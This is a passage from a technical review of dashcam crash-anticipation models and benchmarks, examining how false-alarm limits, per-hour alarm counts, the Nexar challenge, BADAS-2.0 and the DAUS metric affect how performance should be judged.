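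The results on CAP-DATA, with the false alarm rate limited to 10%, are consistent with this. The table includes DSTA and GSC, a graph-based model from 2023, for comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained and tested all three models on the same videos of accidents involving the camera car.

| Model | AUC, 0.5 s ahead | AUC, 1.0 s ahead | AUC, 1.5 s ahead | Mean AUC | mTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTA | 0.386 | 0.282 | 0.191 | 0.286 | 0.80 s |
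| GSC | 0.418 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.82 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.675 | 0.398 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.86 s |

Half a second before the accident, the new model is far ahead of GSC. At 1.5 seconds its lead almost disappears, and on DADA-2000 the two are nearly tied (0.140 against 0.139). This may be partly because the model spreads its scores over several moments, but Zhao and colleagues point out that there is also less to see that early.

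The 20 scores also explain only part of the improvement. A simpler network with one risk score per frame had a mean AUC of 0.283. Giving it only the half-second video encoder raised this to 0.370, giving it only the 20 scores lowered it to 0.248, and giving it both raised it to 0.429. Predicting the time of a crash apparently helps only if the network has information about motion.

### How the limit changes the scores

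The choice of limit affects the scores much more than the choice of model. These are the new model's results on CAP-DATA:

| Limit on the false alarm rate | AUC, 0.5 s ahead | AUC, 1.0 s ahead | AUC, 1.5 s ahead | Mean AUC | Random guessing | mTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.716 | 0.831 | 0.5 | 1.59 s |
| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.398 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.05 | 0.86 s |
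| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.005 | 0.44 s |

Without a limit on false alarms, the model seems to anticipate accidents well even 1.5 seconds ahead. With a 1% limit, it catches on average a third of them half a second ahead and about one in 43 at 1.5 seconds. The early predictions depend almost entirely on thresholds that also produce many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion, calling the early predictions "often spurious".

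Missed accidents lower the mTTA to 0.44 seconds, so the alarms that do sound come earlier than that on average. But a driver who needs a second to react would rarely get a useful warning at this setting.

The limited mTTA is a less convincing measure than the limited AUC. On CAP-DATA, the older model that Fang and colleagues released with that dataset had a mean AUC of 0.036 at the 10% limit, which is worse than random guessing. Yet its mTTA was 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for the simpler network with one risk score per frame, even though that network's mean AUC was eight times higher.

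The reason may be that the two measures use different negatives. For mTTA, the negative clip is the part of the same video before the anomaly onset, so it always comes earlier than the positive clip. A score that simply rises as the video plays would be low in the negative clip and high in the positive one, and recurrent networks can learn such a rise from trimmed clips. This explanation is only a guess, since Zhao and colleagues don't discuss the result. Taking negatives from separate drives and from random points in time would rule it out.

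### From percentages to alarms per hour

An hour contains 7,200 half-second segments, so at a false alarm rate of 10%, up to 720 of them could set off the alarm. A limit of 1% still allows 72. Zhao and colleagues describe more than one false alarm per minute as unacceptable. With half-second segments, one per minute is a rate of 0.83%, and their default limit of 10% is twelve times that.

This assumes every alarmed segment is a separate alarm. But a parked van that looks dangerous would probably keep the risk score high for several segments in a row, and the driver would hear one warning. If each false alarm lasted three seconds, 720 alarmed segments would be 120 warnings.

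The paper also describes its negatives as half-second segments when it defines AUC, but as stretches from the start of a video to the anomaly onset when it describes the experiments. It doesn't give the average length of these stretches. If it were four seconds, an hour would contain 900 of them.

| | Half-second segments, each a separate alarm | Half-second segments, with three-second alarms merged | Four-second stretches |
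|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10% | 720 an hour | 120 an hour | 90 an hour |
| Limit of 1% | 72 an hour | 12 an hour | 9 an hour |
| Rate equal to one false alarm a minute | 0.83% | 5% | 6.7% |

So the same 10% could mean anything from 90 to 720 false alarms an hour. At the low end of that range, the default limit is only slightly looser than one a minute. Ordinary driving may also be less eventful than the minutes before a crash, which would reduce all these figures. But even one false alarm a minute is a very lenient standard, since it would give the average American driver about 60 a day.

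### How many false alarms do drivers accept?

The most direct evidence comes from a 1996 study, *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, in which Lerner, Dekker and colleagues fitted 15 drivers' cars with equipment that sounded at random times during normal trips for nine weeks. Some signals required a simple response and stood in for real warnings, while others required none and stood in for false ones. The drivers rated their annoyance daily and weekly.

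The researchers tested false tones at average rates of four an hour, one an hour, one every four hours and one every eight hours, and a false spoken warning once an hour. Four tones an hour and one spoken warning an hour were significantly more annoying than the rest, and the researchers judged both unacceptable. The less frequent tones seemed potentially reasonable, although the drivers differed widely in how much they minded.

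The study had 15 drivers, too few to give more than a rough range, and Lerner and colleagues call it preliminary. Its tones also had nothing to do with traffic. People may tolerate more false alarms from a system they believe protects them, or fewer from one that makes them fear an imminent collision. Still, a limit between one and four tones an hour is far below one a minute.

If each half-second segment counts separately, one false alarm an hour is a false alarm rate of 0.014%. The lowest limit that Zhao and colleagues tested was 1%, about 70 times higher. Recall can't rise as the limit tightens, so their results at 1% imply that their model's recall at one false alarm an hour would be at most about 15% averaged over the three horizons, and at most about 2% at 1.5 seconds ahead.

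*Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) provides much better evidence about real warnings. It uses data collected from 1,958 privately owned General Motors cars for about a year. The cars had a camera that warned of an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead, following too closely and drifting out of the lane. Owners could turn the warnings off.

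At its most sensitive setting, the collision system issued a median of 1.1 imminent-collision alerts per 100 miles, or about one every three hours at the average American speed. Lane warnings were much more frequent, at 37.4 per 100 miles, or nearly 12 an hour. These rates include correct warnings as well as false ones. Drivers turned off the lane warnings far more often than the collision alerts.

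| Signal | Share of driving time with collision alerts off | Share of driving time with lane warnings off |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating seat (Cadillac) | 6% | 38% |
| Beeps (Chevrolet) | 17% | 71% |

The number of warnings is probably one reason for the difference, but not the only one. A driver who changes lanes without signalling already knows the car is leaving its lane and gains nothing from a lane-departure warning, whereas a collision alert might prevent a crash. The warning signal also seems to matter, as it did in the 1996 study, although Cadillac and Chevrolet owners may differ in other ways.

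The cars kept recording when an alert would have sounded even if the driver had turned it off. With lane warnings off, a median of 48.4 per 100 miles would have sounded, compared with 37.4 when they were on. The drivers who got the most warnings may have been the most likely to turn them off, or the warnings may have made drivers keep to their lane or signal more often.

### Do false warnings make drivers ignore real ones?

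Lerner and colleagues expected frequent false alarms to lead some drivers to turn the system off, and to make those who left it on react more slowly and less reliably to real warnings. The General Motors data fit the first concern better than the second. Flannagan and colleagues checked how often drivers failed to brake between 0.4 and 3 seconds after an imminent-collision alert.

| Situation at the alert | Share of alerts | Driver didn't brake |
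|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 19% | 19% |
| Vehicle ahead stopped | 0.4% | 24% |
| Vehicle ahead slower or accelerating | 31% | 54% |
| Oncoming traffic (false alert) | 2% | 66% |
| Vehicle ahead no longer detected four seconds later | 47% | 81% |

Drivers braked after about four in five alerts for a slowing vehicle but only one in three for oncoming traffic, so they seem to have looked at the road and decided for themselves whether to brake. Some of those who braked for a slowing vehicle would have done so without an alert, so we can't tell from the table how much the warnings helped. When the system was off, drivers braked only 0.11 seconds later.

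Over the year, Flannagan and colleagues found no substantial evidence that drivers adapted to the alerts in harmful ways. But the collision system gave so few false alarms that this doesn't show how drivers would respond to 60 an hour. Its alerts were also easy to check, because they relied on a visible vehicle ahead. An anticipation model might warn about a child who hasn't yet stepped out from behind a van, and a driver who sees nothing wrong could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

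The same system shows why a warning can be useful despite low precision. At 1.1 alerts per 100 miles, a car gives about 3,300 imminent-collision alerts for every recorded crash it is in. Even if an alert came before every crash, only 0.03% of alerts would be followed by one. Yet drivers kept the system on 83% to 94% of the time. They presumably judged it by how often it interrupted them and whether the alerts made sense, rather than by how many alerts ended in a crash.

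### The case for counting per hour

The number of false alarms per hour is more informative for a driver than precision or a percentage of clips, because it doesn't depend on how many crashes the researchers put in the test set or how long they made each clip.

Changing that length alone can have a large effect on the false alarm rate. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) predicts when drivers will take back control from an assistance system. At one alarm setting, the false alarm rate was 5.3% when the researchers counted short intervals and 10.0% when they counted the longer windows that contained them. According to the paper, neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

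Counting false alarms per hour requires a rule for merging alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tests programs that monitor a self-driving car's planned path, merges consecutive alarms into one event. It then sets each monitor's threshold to give the same number of false events per minute and compares how many dangerous episodes each one detects. Some warning systems merge alarms themselves. Wang and colleagues' system in *Observe Before You Alert* makes a decision every second, and a separate step turns these decisions into a small number of alerts for the driver.

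A rate per hour still depends on where the car is driving. A driver passes more pedestrians and junctions in an hour in a city than in an hour on a motorway, so researchers would have to report the kind of road or give a separate rate for each. A rate per 100 miles, which Flannagan and colleagues use, has the same weakness. It also makes slow city traffic look worse, because the same distance takes longer there.

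The main practical obstacle is too little video. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses 50 minutes of driving, cut into 20-second scenes, and acknowledges that this is too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Its lowest setting is one every two minutes. Measuring a rate of one an hour to within about 20% would take roughly 100 hours of video, enough for 100 false alarms, and measuring one every eight hours would take 800 hours.

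This footage would be much easier to collect than crash footage, because almost any ordinary drive would do. Researchers could choose a threshold that gives one false alarm an hour on long recordings of normal driving, then use the same threshold on crash clips to measure recall and lead time. They would need similar cameras for both, to avoid the difference in sources that complicates CCD's scores.

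*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for takeovers, using a benchmark drawn from 162 hours of driving with assistance systems. At one false alarm an hour, its best model detected 28% of the moments when drivers took back control. But the model's inputs included the driver's own braking and steering, so it was partly recognising takeovers that had already begun. When the researchers removed those signals and required a prediction at least a second ahead, no model detected more than 2%. Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, so dashcam models could do better or worse at predicting crashes at the same false-alarm rate.

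## How do newer benchmarks test anticipation?

In the 2025 Nexar challenge, a model sees video that stops between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before a collision or near miss, and it gives one risk score for the whole clip. The challenge gives no extra credit for early alarms, and the best published models now average about 94%. A newer measure, the Driver-Aware Utility Score, counts lead time again, but this brings back an old problem. A system that always raised the alarm would probably score about as well as the best model in its comparison.

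### The Nexar dataset

Moura and colleagues took their videos from Nexar dashcams in American cities and suburbs. These cameras save a recording when their motion sensor registers hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of recordings into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. The public dataset has 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 normal videos, most about 40 seconds long.

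Each dangerous video has labels for the event and the alert time, the earliest moment a driver should step in. The alert time comes 1.6 seconds before the event on average, and 4.5 seconds at most.

All the videos come from the same kind of camera and the same trigger, so a model can't separate the two groups by their source, as it might on CCD. Hard braking alone shouldn't distinguish them either, since many of the normal videos presumably contain it too. But the "normal driving" videos aren't a sample of ordinary driving, because an uneventful hour on a motorway would produce no recording.

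Moura and colleagues also limited the dataset to events in which a car or lorry hit, or nearly hit, the front of the camera car. They left out events involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and fixed objects.

### Stopping the video before the event

For the test set, the researchers cut up to three clips of about ten seconds from each dangerous video, ending 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event. They made each of the two earlier cuts only if the alert time came before it. In a sample record that Nexar published with the dataset, the alert is at 19.299 seconds and the event is 1.07 seconds later, at 20.367. This video would give clips ending at 19.867 and 19.367 seconds, but none ending 1.5 seconds before the event, because the annotators saw no reason to act at that point. Normal videos have no event, so the researchers invented event times near the middle and cut those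 videos in the same way.

The score is the mean AP across the three groups of clips. In this invented test, each group has three dangerous clips (D) and three normal ones (N).

| Clips end | Clips ranked by risk score, highest first | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s before | D D N D N N | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.92 |
| 1.0 s before | D N D D N N | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.81 |
| 1.5 s before | N D D N N D | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3 = 0.56 |

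The model's final score is the mean of the three, 0.76.

Suppose another model raises alarms at random, and one falls eight seconds before a crash. Standard time-to-accident would count that as an eight-second lead. In this benchmark, the alarm's only effect is to raise that clip's score, and random alarms raise the scores of normal clips just as often. A model that gives every clip the same score gets 50% in each group. The two older models that Goldshmidt and colleagues tested on these clips had an AP close to chance, so they would have gained nothing from their long leads.

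Even with a fixed horizon, each clip gets only one score, so a model whose risk score was high for all ten seconds does as well as one whose score rose only when the danger appeared. The longest warning tested is also just 1.5 seconds. By the braking estimate given earlier, a driver who needs a second to react can't stop from 50 km/h in that time.

The three groups also contain different accidents. Sudden ones appear only in the group whose clips end 0.5 seconds before the event, because nobody could have foreseen them earlier. This probably explains why Nexar's own BADAS-2.0 has a higher AP one second before the event (95.7%) than half a second before it (94.3%). Testing the same accidents at all three horizons would show how much a model's AP falls when clips end earlier.

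The test set has 1,344 clips, half of them dangerous, but they come from only 568 videos. Clips from the same video overlap almost completely, so the 672 normal clips contain less than an hour of distinct footage. That is far too little to measure how often a driver would get false alarms.

### The challenge and its winners

The competition ran until 4 May 2025 and drew 282 teams, which made 1,625 submissions. Teams could follow their scores on one half of the test set, while the other half decided the final ranking. This split is a good safeguard against picking a model version that happens to suit the test clips, although Moura and colleagues don't specify whether they kept clips from the same video in the same half.

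Nexar announced the winners without their scores or methods. First place went to Paul Endresen of the company 3LC, and second to two Chinese students, Wang Zhiyao and Yu Yuchen. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the winner scored 88.5% and the runner-up 87.5%. An honourable mention went to a team that included the two researchers who led the work on the false-alarm-limited measure from the previous section.

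Hicsonmez and colleagues later reached 89.5% with a model trained on CAP-DATA and then on Nexar's videos. That is one point above the winner, a difference that could easily be chance with so few test videos. Their method is public. Like most models, theirs learns to treat every frame shortly before an accident as equally positive, but it also learns a target that rises from 0 two seconds before the accident to 1 at the impact. The target rises quickly at first, reaching 0.82 with one second to go. The model is also trained to rank later moments above earlier ones. On CAP-DATA, the rising target improved the mean AUC under a 10% limit on false alarms from 0.42 to 0.48, and the ranking added almost nothing.

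The Nexar result looks much less impressive under the same limit. The figures Hicsonmez and colleagues report imply a mean AUC of about 0.51 on Nexar for a model trained on its videos. At 1.5 seconds before the event, that model's average recall under the limit was only about 37%. A model with no training on Nexar's videos had a mean AUC of 0.36. That drop is close to 30%, though Hicsonmez and colleagues call it slight, and a carmaker with different cameras might face a similar one.

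### BADAS-2.0

Nexar's researchers have trained on far more video than the competitors had. For BADAS-2.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues enlarged the training set to 178,500 videos, partly with clips that BADAS-1.0 had flagged as risky. If human annotators saw no danger in a flagged clip, the researchers added it as a negative example to teach the new model to avoid the old one's false alarms.

Most of the added videos are negative. Positives rose only from 20,000 to 24,100, while ordinary negatives rose from 20,000 to 119,500, and another 34,900 videos show hard braking. So it makes sense that the biggest improvement was in false alarms. The table shows results on the challenge's test set, with the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.75. Flash and Flash-Lite are smaller versions of BADAS-2.0.

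| Model | Parameters | AP, 0.5 s | AP, 1.0 s | AP, 1.5 s | Mean | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | 93.5% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | 94.3% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 4.6% |
| Flash | 86 million | 94.5% | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.1% | 9.7% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 million | 94.6% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 93.3% | 12.2% |

BADAS-2.0 and Flash have nearly the same mean AP, but Flash raises twice as many false alarms at the same threshold. A buyer who looked only at AP would miss this difference, though part of it may disappear if each model gets its own threshold.

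Each clip in this test gets one score, based on two seconds of video. An hour contains 1,800 such stretches, so a false alarm rate of 4.6% would mean about 83 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving should produce fewer, because the normal clips come from recordings that a sudden movement triggered, but nobody can calculate how many fewer from these clips. Nexar could measure the hourly rate, having already run BADAS-1.0 over millions of drives, but the paper doesn't report one.

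The ten-group test set described earlier covers the animals, pedestrians and cyclists that the challenge leaves out. BADAS-2.0 warned earliest at intersections, 1.76 seconds ahead on average. On the animal clips, its false alarm rate was 3.7%, half that of BADAS-1.0, so it didn't achieve its higher recall there by raising more false alarms.

The largest model, BADAS-2.0, had the shortest average lead time at 1.31 seconds, compared with 1.42 for Flash and 1.46 for Flash-Lite. Goldshmidt and colleagues say its average is lower because it also catches sudden events that the smaller models miss. That can't be the whole explanation, because BADAS-2.0 still comes last when missed events count as zero seconds, with an average of 1.20 seconds against 1.28 for Flash and 1.25 for Flash-Lite. It must therefore warn later than the smaller models about at least some of the events that they catch too.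 These later warnings may be a trade-off for its lower false alarm rate.

### Speed on small devices

At eight frames per second, a BADAS model has 125 milliseconds to process each new frame. On an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, BADAS-2.0 takes 34 milliseconds, Flash takes 4.8 milliseconds and Flash-Lite takes 2.8 milliseconds. On Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots and vehicles, they take 41, 12.5 and 5.9 milliseconds. All three are fast enough on both, although Jetson Thor is much more powerful than the chip in an ordinary dashcam.

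The paper reports that Flash-Lite runs 893 times faster than BADAS-1.0, which took 2.5 seconds. Preparing the video took 2.2 of those seconds, and the team removed nearly all of that time by keeping recent frames in memory. BADAS-1.0's network took about 0.28 seconds, so Flash-Lite's network is roughly 100 times faster.

The developers used two training steps to keep the small model accurate. They first trained it to predict hidden parts of 2.25 million unlabelled driving videos. Then they used distillation, training it to match the large model's risk scores as well as the human labels. On the ten-group test, a small network without either step had an AP of 69% and a false alarm rate of 35.5%. The first step raised AP to 97% and lowered the false alarm rate to 20.6%. Distillation added only one point of AP but cut the false alarm rate to 9.1%.

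The small models' heatmaps also seem to highlight the hazard more often than BADAS-2.0's. On 1,894 clips in which annotators had drawn a box around the hazard, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the box 52% of the time for BADAS-2.0, 70% for Flash-Lite and 72% for Flash. A random point would fall inside it 11.5% of the time. A heatmap is only a rough guide to what drives the score, so it is uncertain whether the hazard affected BADAS-2.0's score in the other 48% of clips.

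### One score for everything a driver needs

A model with a high AP may still be annoying at the threshold somebody has to choose. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Driver-Aware Utility Score (DAUS), which multiplies four quantities between 0 and 1 and takes the fourth root:

DAUS = (ranking × recall × precision × lead)^(1/4)

The ranking term is average precision (AP), averaged over several times before the event, much as in the Nexar challenge. Recall is calculated over whole videos, as usual, but precision is the share of alerted time steps where an alert was warranted. The lead term is the mean time-to-accident divided by a target, capped at 1. Multiplying the four terms is meant to penalize a system that fails at any one of them, because a zero in one term makes the whole score zero.

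The evaluation covered six systems and 1,219 videos: 667 from Nexar, 326 from DoTA, 127 from DAD and 99 from DADA-2000. Of these videos, 794 were dangerous. Each system made one decision per second, for a total of 11,149. The table includes four of the six systems. Its lead values were back-calculated from the published DAUS, and the last row is an estimate.

| System | Ranking | Recall | Precision | Lead | DAUS |
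|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAlert, Wang and colleagues' own | 0.503 | 0.884 | 0.188 | 0.68 | 0.488 |
| Open-BADAS | 0.512 | 0.882 | 0.184 | 0.61 | 0.475 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.504 | 0.712 | 0.173 | 0.57 | 0.434 |
| MViT-V2-S, a video transformer | 0.530 | 0.750 | 0.129 | 0.68 | 0.433 |
| Always raising the alarm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.49 |

The two best systems caught 88% of the dangerous videos, but fewer than one in five of the seconds in which they raised an alert were labeled "alert". The paper's other scores imply that about 12% of all seconds had that label, so a system that always raised the alarm would have a precision of about 12%. VLAlert's precision of 19% is not far above that.

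By the same arithmetic, VLAlert gave false alarms in about 41% of the seconds that didn't call for an alert. Catching 88% of the videos isn't difficult at that rate, because a program that alerted at random in 41% of seconds would alert at least once in 93% of five-second stretches.

These figures may slightly understate VLAlert's performance. Twelve percent of 11,149 seconds is fewer than two seconds per dangerous video, although the paper's rule labels up to the last five seconds before an event. If the precision figure counted only alerts in the last two seconds as correct, some of the "false" alerts were just early. The figures also leave out VLAlert's final step, which merges alerts and enforces a three-second pause between them. A driver would therefore hear fewer alerts than the 41% figure suggests, but the paper doesn't give the number per hour.

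The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with DAUS itself, which is that a system that always raises the alarm can score about as well as the best system. It has perfect recall and the longest possible lead, so if its ranking score is about the same as the weaker models', its DAUS is about 0.49. Multiplying the components doesn't lower the score enough, because precision can't fall below the share of seconds labelled "alert", and the fourth root shrinks the penalty further. Replacing precision with a limit on false alarms per hour would prevent this.

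The DAUS score also doesn't show why one model scores higher than another. VLAlert and Open-BADAS have nearly equal recall and precision, and Open-BADAS is slightly better at ranking. VLAlert's DAUS is higher almost entirely because its alerts come earlier, but careless alarms can also raise that part of the score.

The comparison with BADAS is also not quite fair. Wang and colleagues trained only the small network on top of the video network in their version of Open-BADAS, but Nexar's researchers had found that training the whole network matters more than any other design choice. Wang and colleagues also chose every system's threshold on the same 1,219 videos they used for the comparison, which probably inflates all the scores.

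The second test is more independent. It uses 221 recordings of drivers taking back control from an assistance system for safety reasons, and nobody adjusted the thresholds for it. VLAlert raised an alert in the last five seconds before 88.7% of the takeovers, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS. But VLAlert's first alert in that window came an average of 3.9 seconds before the takeover, only about a second after the window opened. Every recording ends in a takeover, so the test can't distinguish a system that recognises danger from one that alerts most of the time.

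### General-purpose models that read video and text

VLAlert starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. Several 2026 papers test whether such models can anticipate accidents, with or without extra training. *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (Tatematsu and Takahashi, 2026) gives similar models an easier task, which is to find the time, place and type of a crash in roadside footage that already shows it.

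The accident part of *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* shows models Nexar videos at one frame per second, and each model decides every second whether to give a warning. A correct warning t seconds from the right moment earns e^(−0.05t) points, and this score is divided if the model repeats the warning. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 75 out of 100 when early warnings counted and 56 when they didn't. It gave one warning in 63% of the labelled periods and none in the rest.

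When GPT-5.6-Luna did warn within those periods, its median delay was 2.5 seconds. In Nexar's dataset, the average event comes 1.6 seconds after the alert time, so many of those warnings probably came after the impact. A warning 2.5 seconds late still gets 88% of the points, although a warning after the impact should get none.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B repeated itself three or more times in 53 of 100 periods, which cut its score from 71 to 21. MMDuet2, designed for live video, gave no warnings and scored zero. Every accident video requires a warning, so the test has no uneventful drives on which to count false alarms.

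Training a four-billion-parameter model on a small set that included 600 accident videos raised its score from 42 to 88, higher than GPT-5.6-Luna's. Without credit for early warnings, its score rose only from 31 to 33, so the training seems mainly to have made the model give warnings sooner.

Goldshmidt and colleagues tested vision-language models on the Nexar challenge. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 answers in words, so they asked it a yes-or-no question about a coming collision and used the relative probabilities of the two answers as its risk score. Without extra training, it had a mean AP of 74%, well above the 50% for random scores. After training on 479,214 clips, it reached 86% on the half of the test set that teams could see during the competition. That is close to the winner's score but below the 93% scored by Flash-Lite, a model about 90 times smaller.

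Training Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17,479 pairs of videos and descriptions raised its AUC on DoTA from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.99 for BADAS-2.0. The gap may partly reflect the fact that BADAS-2.0's developer chose the training method and ran the tests. Newer general models may also do better than Gemini 2.5, which dates from 2025.

For now, such models look more useful for explaining an alert than for raising it. Nexar's BADAS-Reason receives the frame with the highest risk score, in which a box marks the suspected danger, and writes a short instruction for the driver. On 887 test cases, its instruction matched the human-written one word for word 44% of the time, compared with 12% before training. This measure is strict, because "brake now" and "brake immediately" count as different answers.

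### Near misses and what the driver does next

Almost half of the dangerous videos in Nexar's public dataset show near-collisions rather than crashes. Counting them as positive is sensible because a warning would have been useful, but it makes the label depend on how the driver reacts. Suppose a van pulls out in front of two cars at the same distance and speed. One driver brakes at once and stops comfortably, so annotators label the video normal. The other looks up late and stops just short of the van, so they label it a near-collision. If both clips end before either driver brakes, they may look the same, and a model would then have no sound basis for ranking one as more dangerous.

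BADAS-2.0's training data has a separate label for hard braking, but these clips seem to count as negatives, since the paper reports that about 88% of the collected videos are negative. A model trained this way learns not to warn before some situations that a driver handled by braking hard. This reduces the number of false alarms counted, but a driver might have wanted the warning. A fairer target for these cases would be several people's judgments of how likely a crash looked when the clip ended, rather than whether one happened.

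No one hears a warning in any of these tests. The takeover recordings come closest to testing how drivers respond to one, because they show when drivers felt they had to act, but those drivers received no warnings from VLAlert. A warning might have made them act sooner, brake harder than necessary or look at the dashboard instead of the road.

Testing whether alerts help drivers would take an experiment on the road, with audible alerts in some cars and silent, recorded ones in others. Crashes are too rare to use as the outcome. At the American rates given earlier, 1,000 drivers would have about 38 police-reported crashes in a year. If alerts prevented a fifth of the crashes in half the group, the two halves would differ by about four crashes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to count near misses and hard braking instead, which are much more frequent,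 and define a near miss in a way that doesn't change when an alert makes the driver brake earlier.
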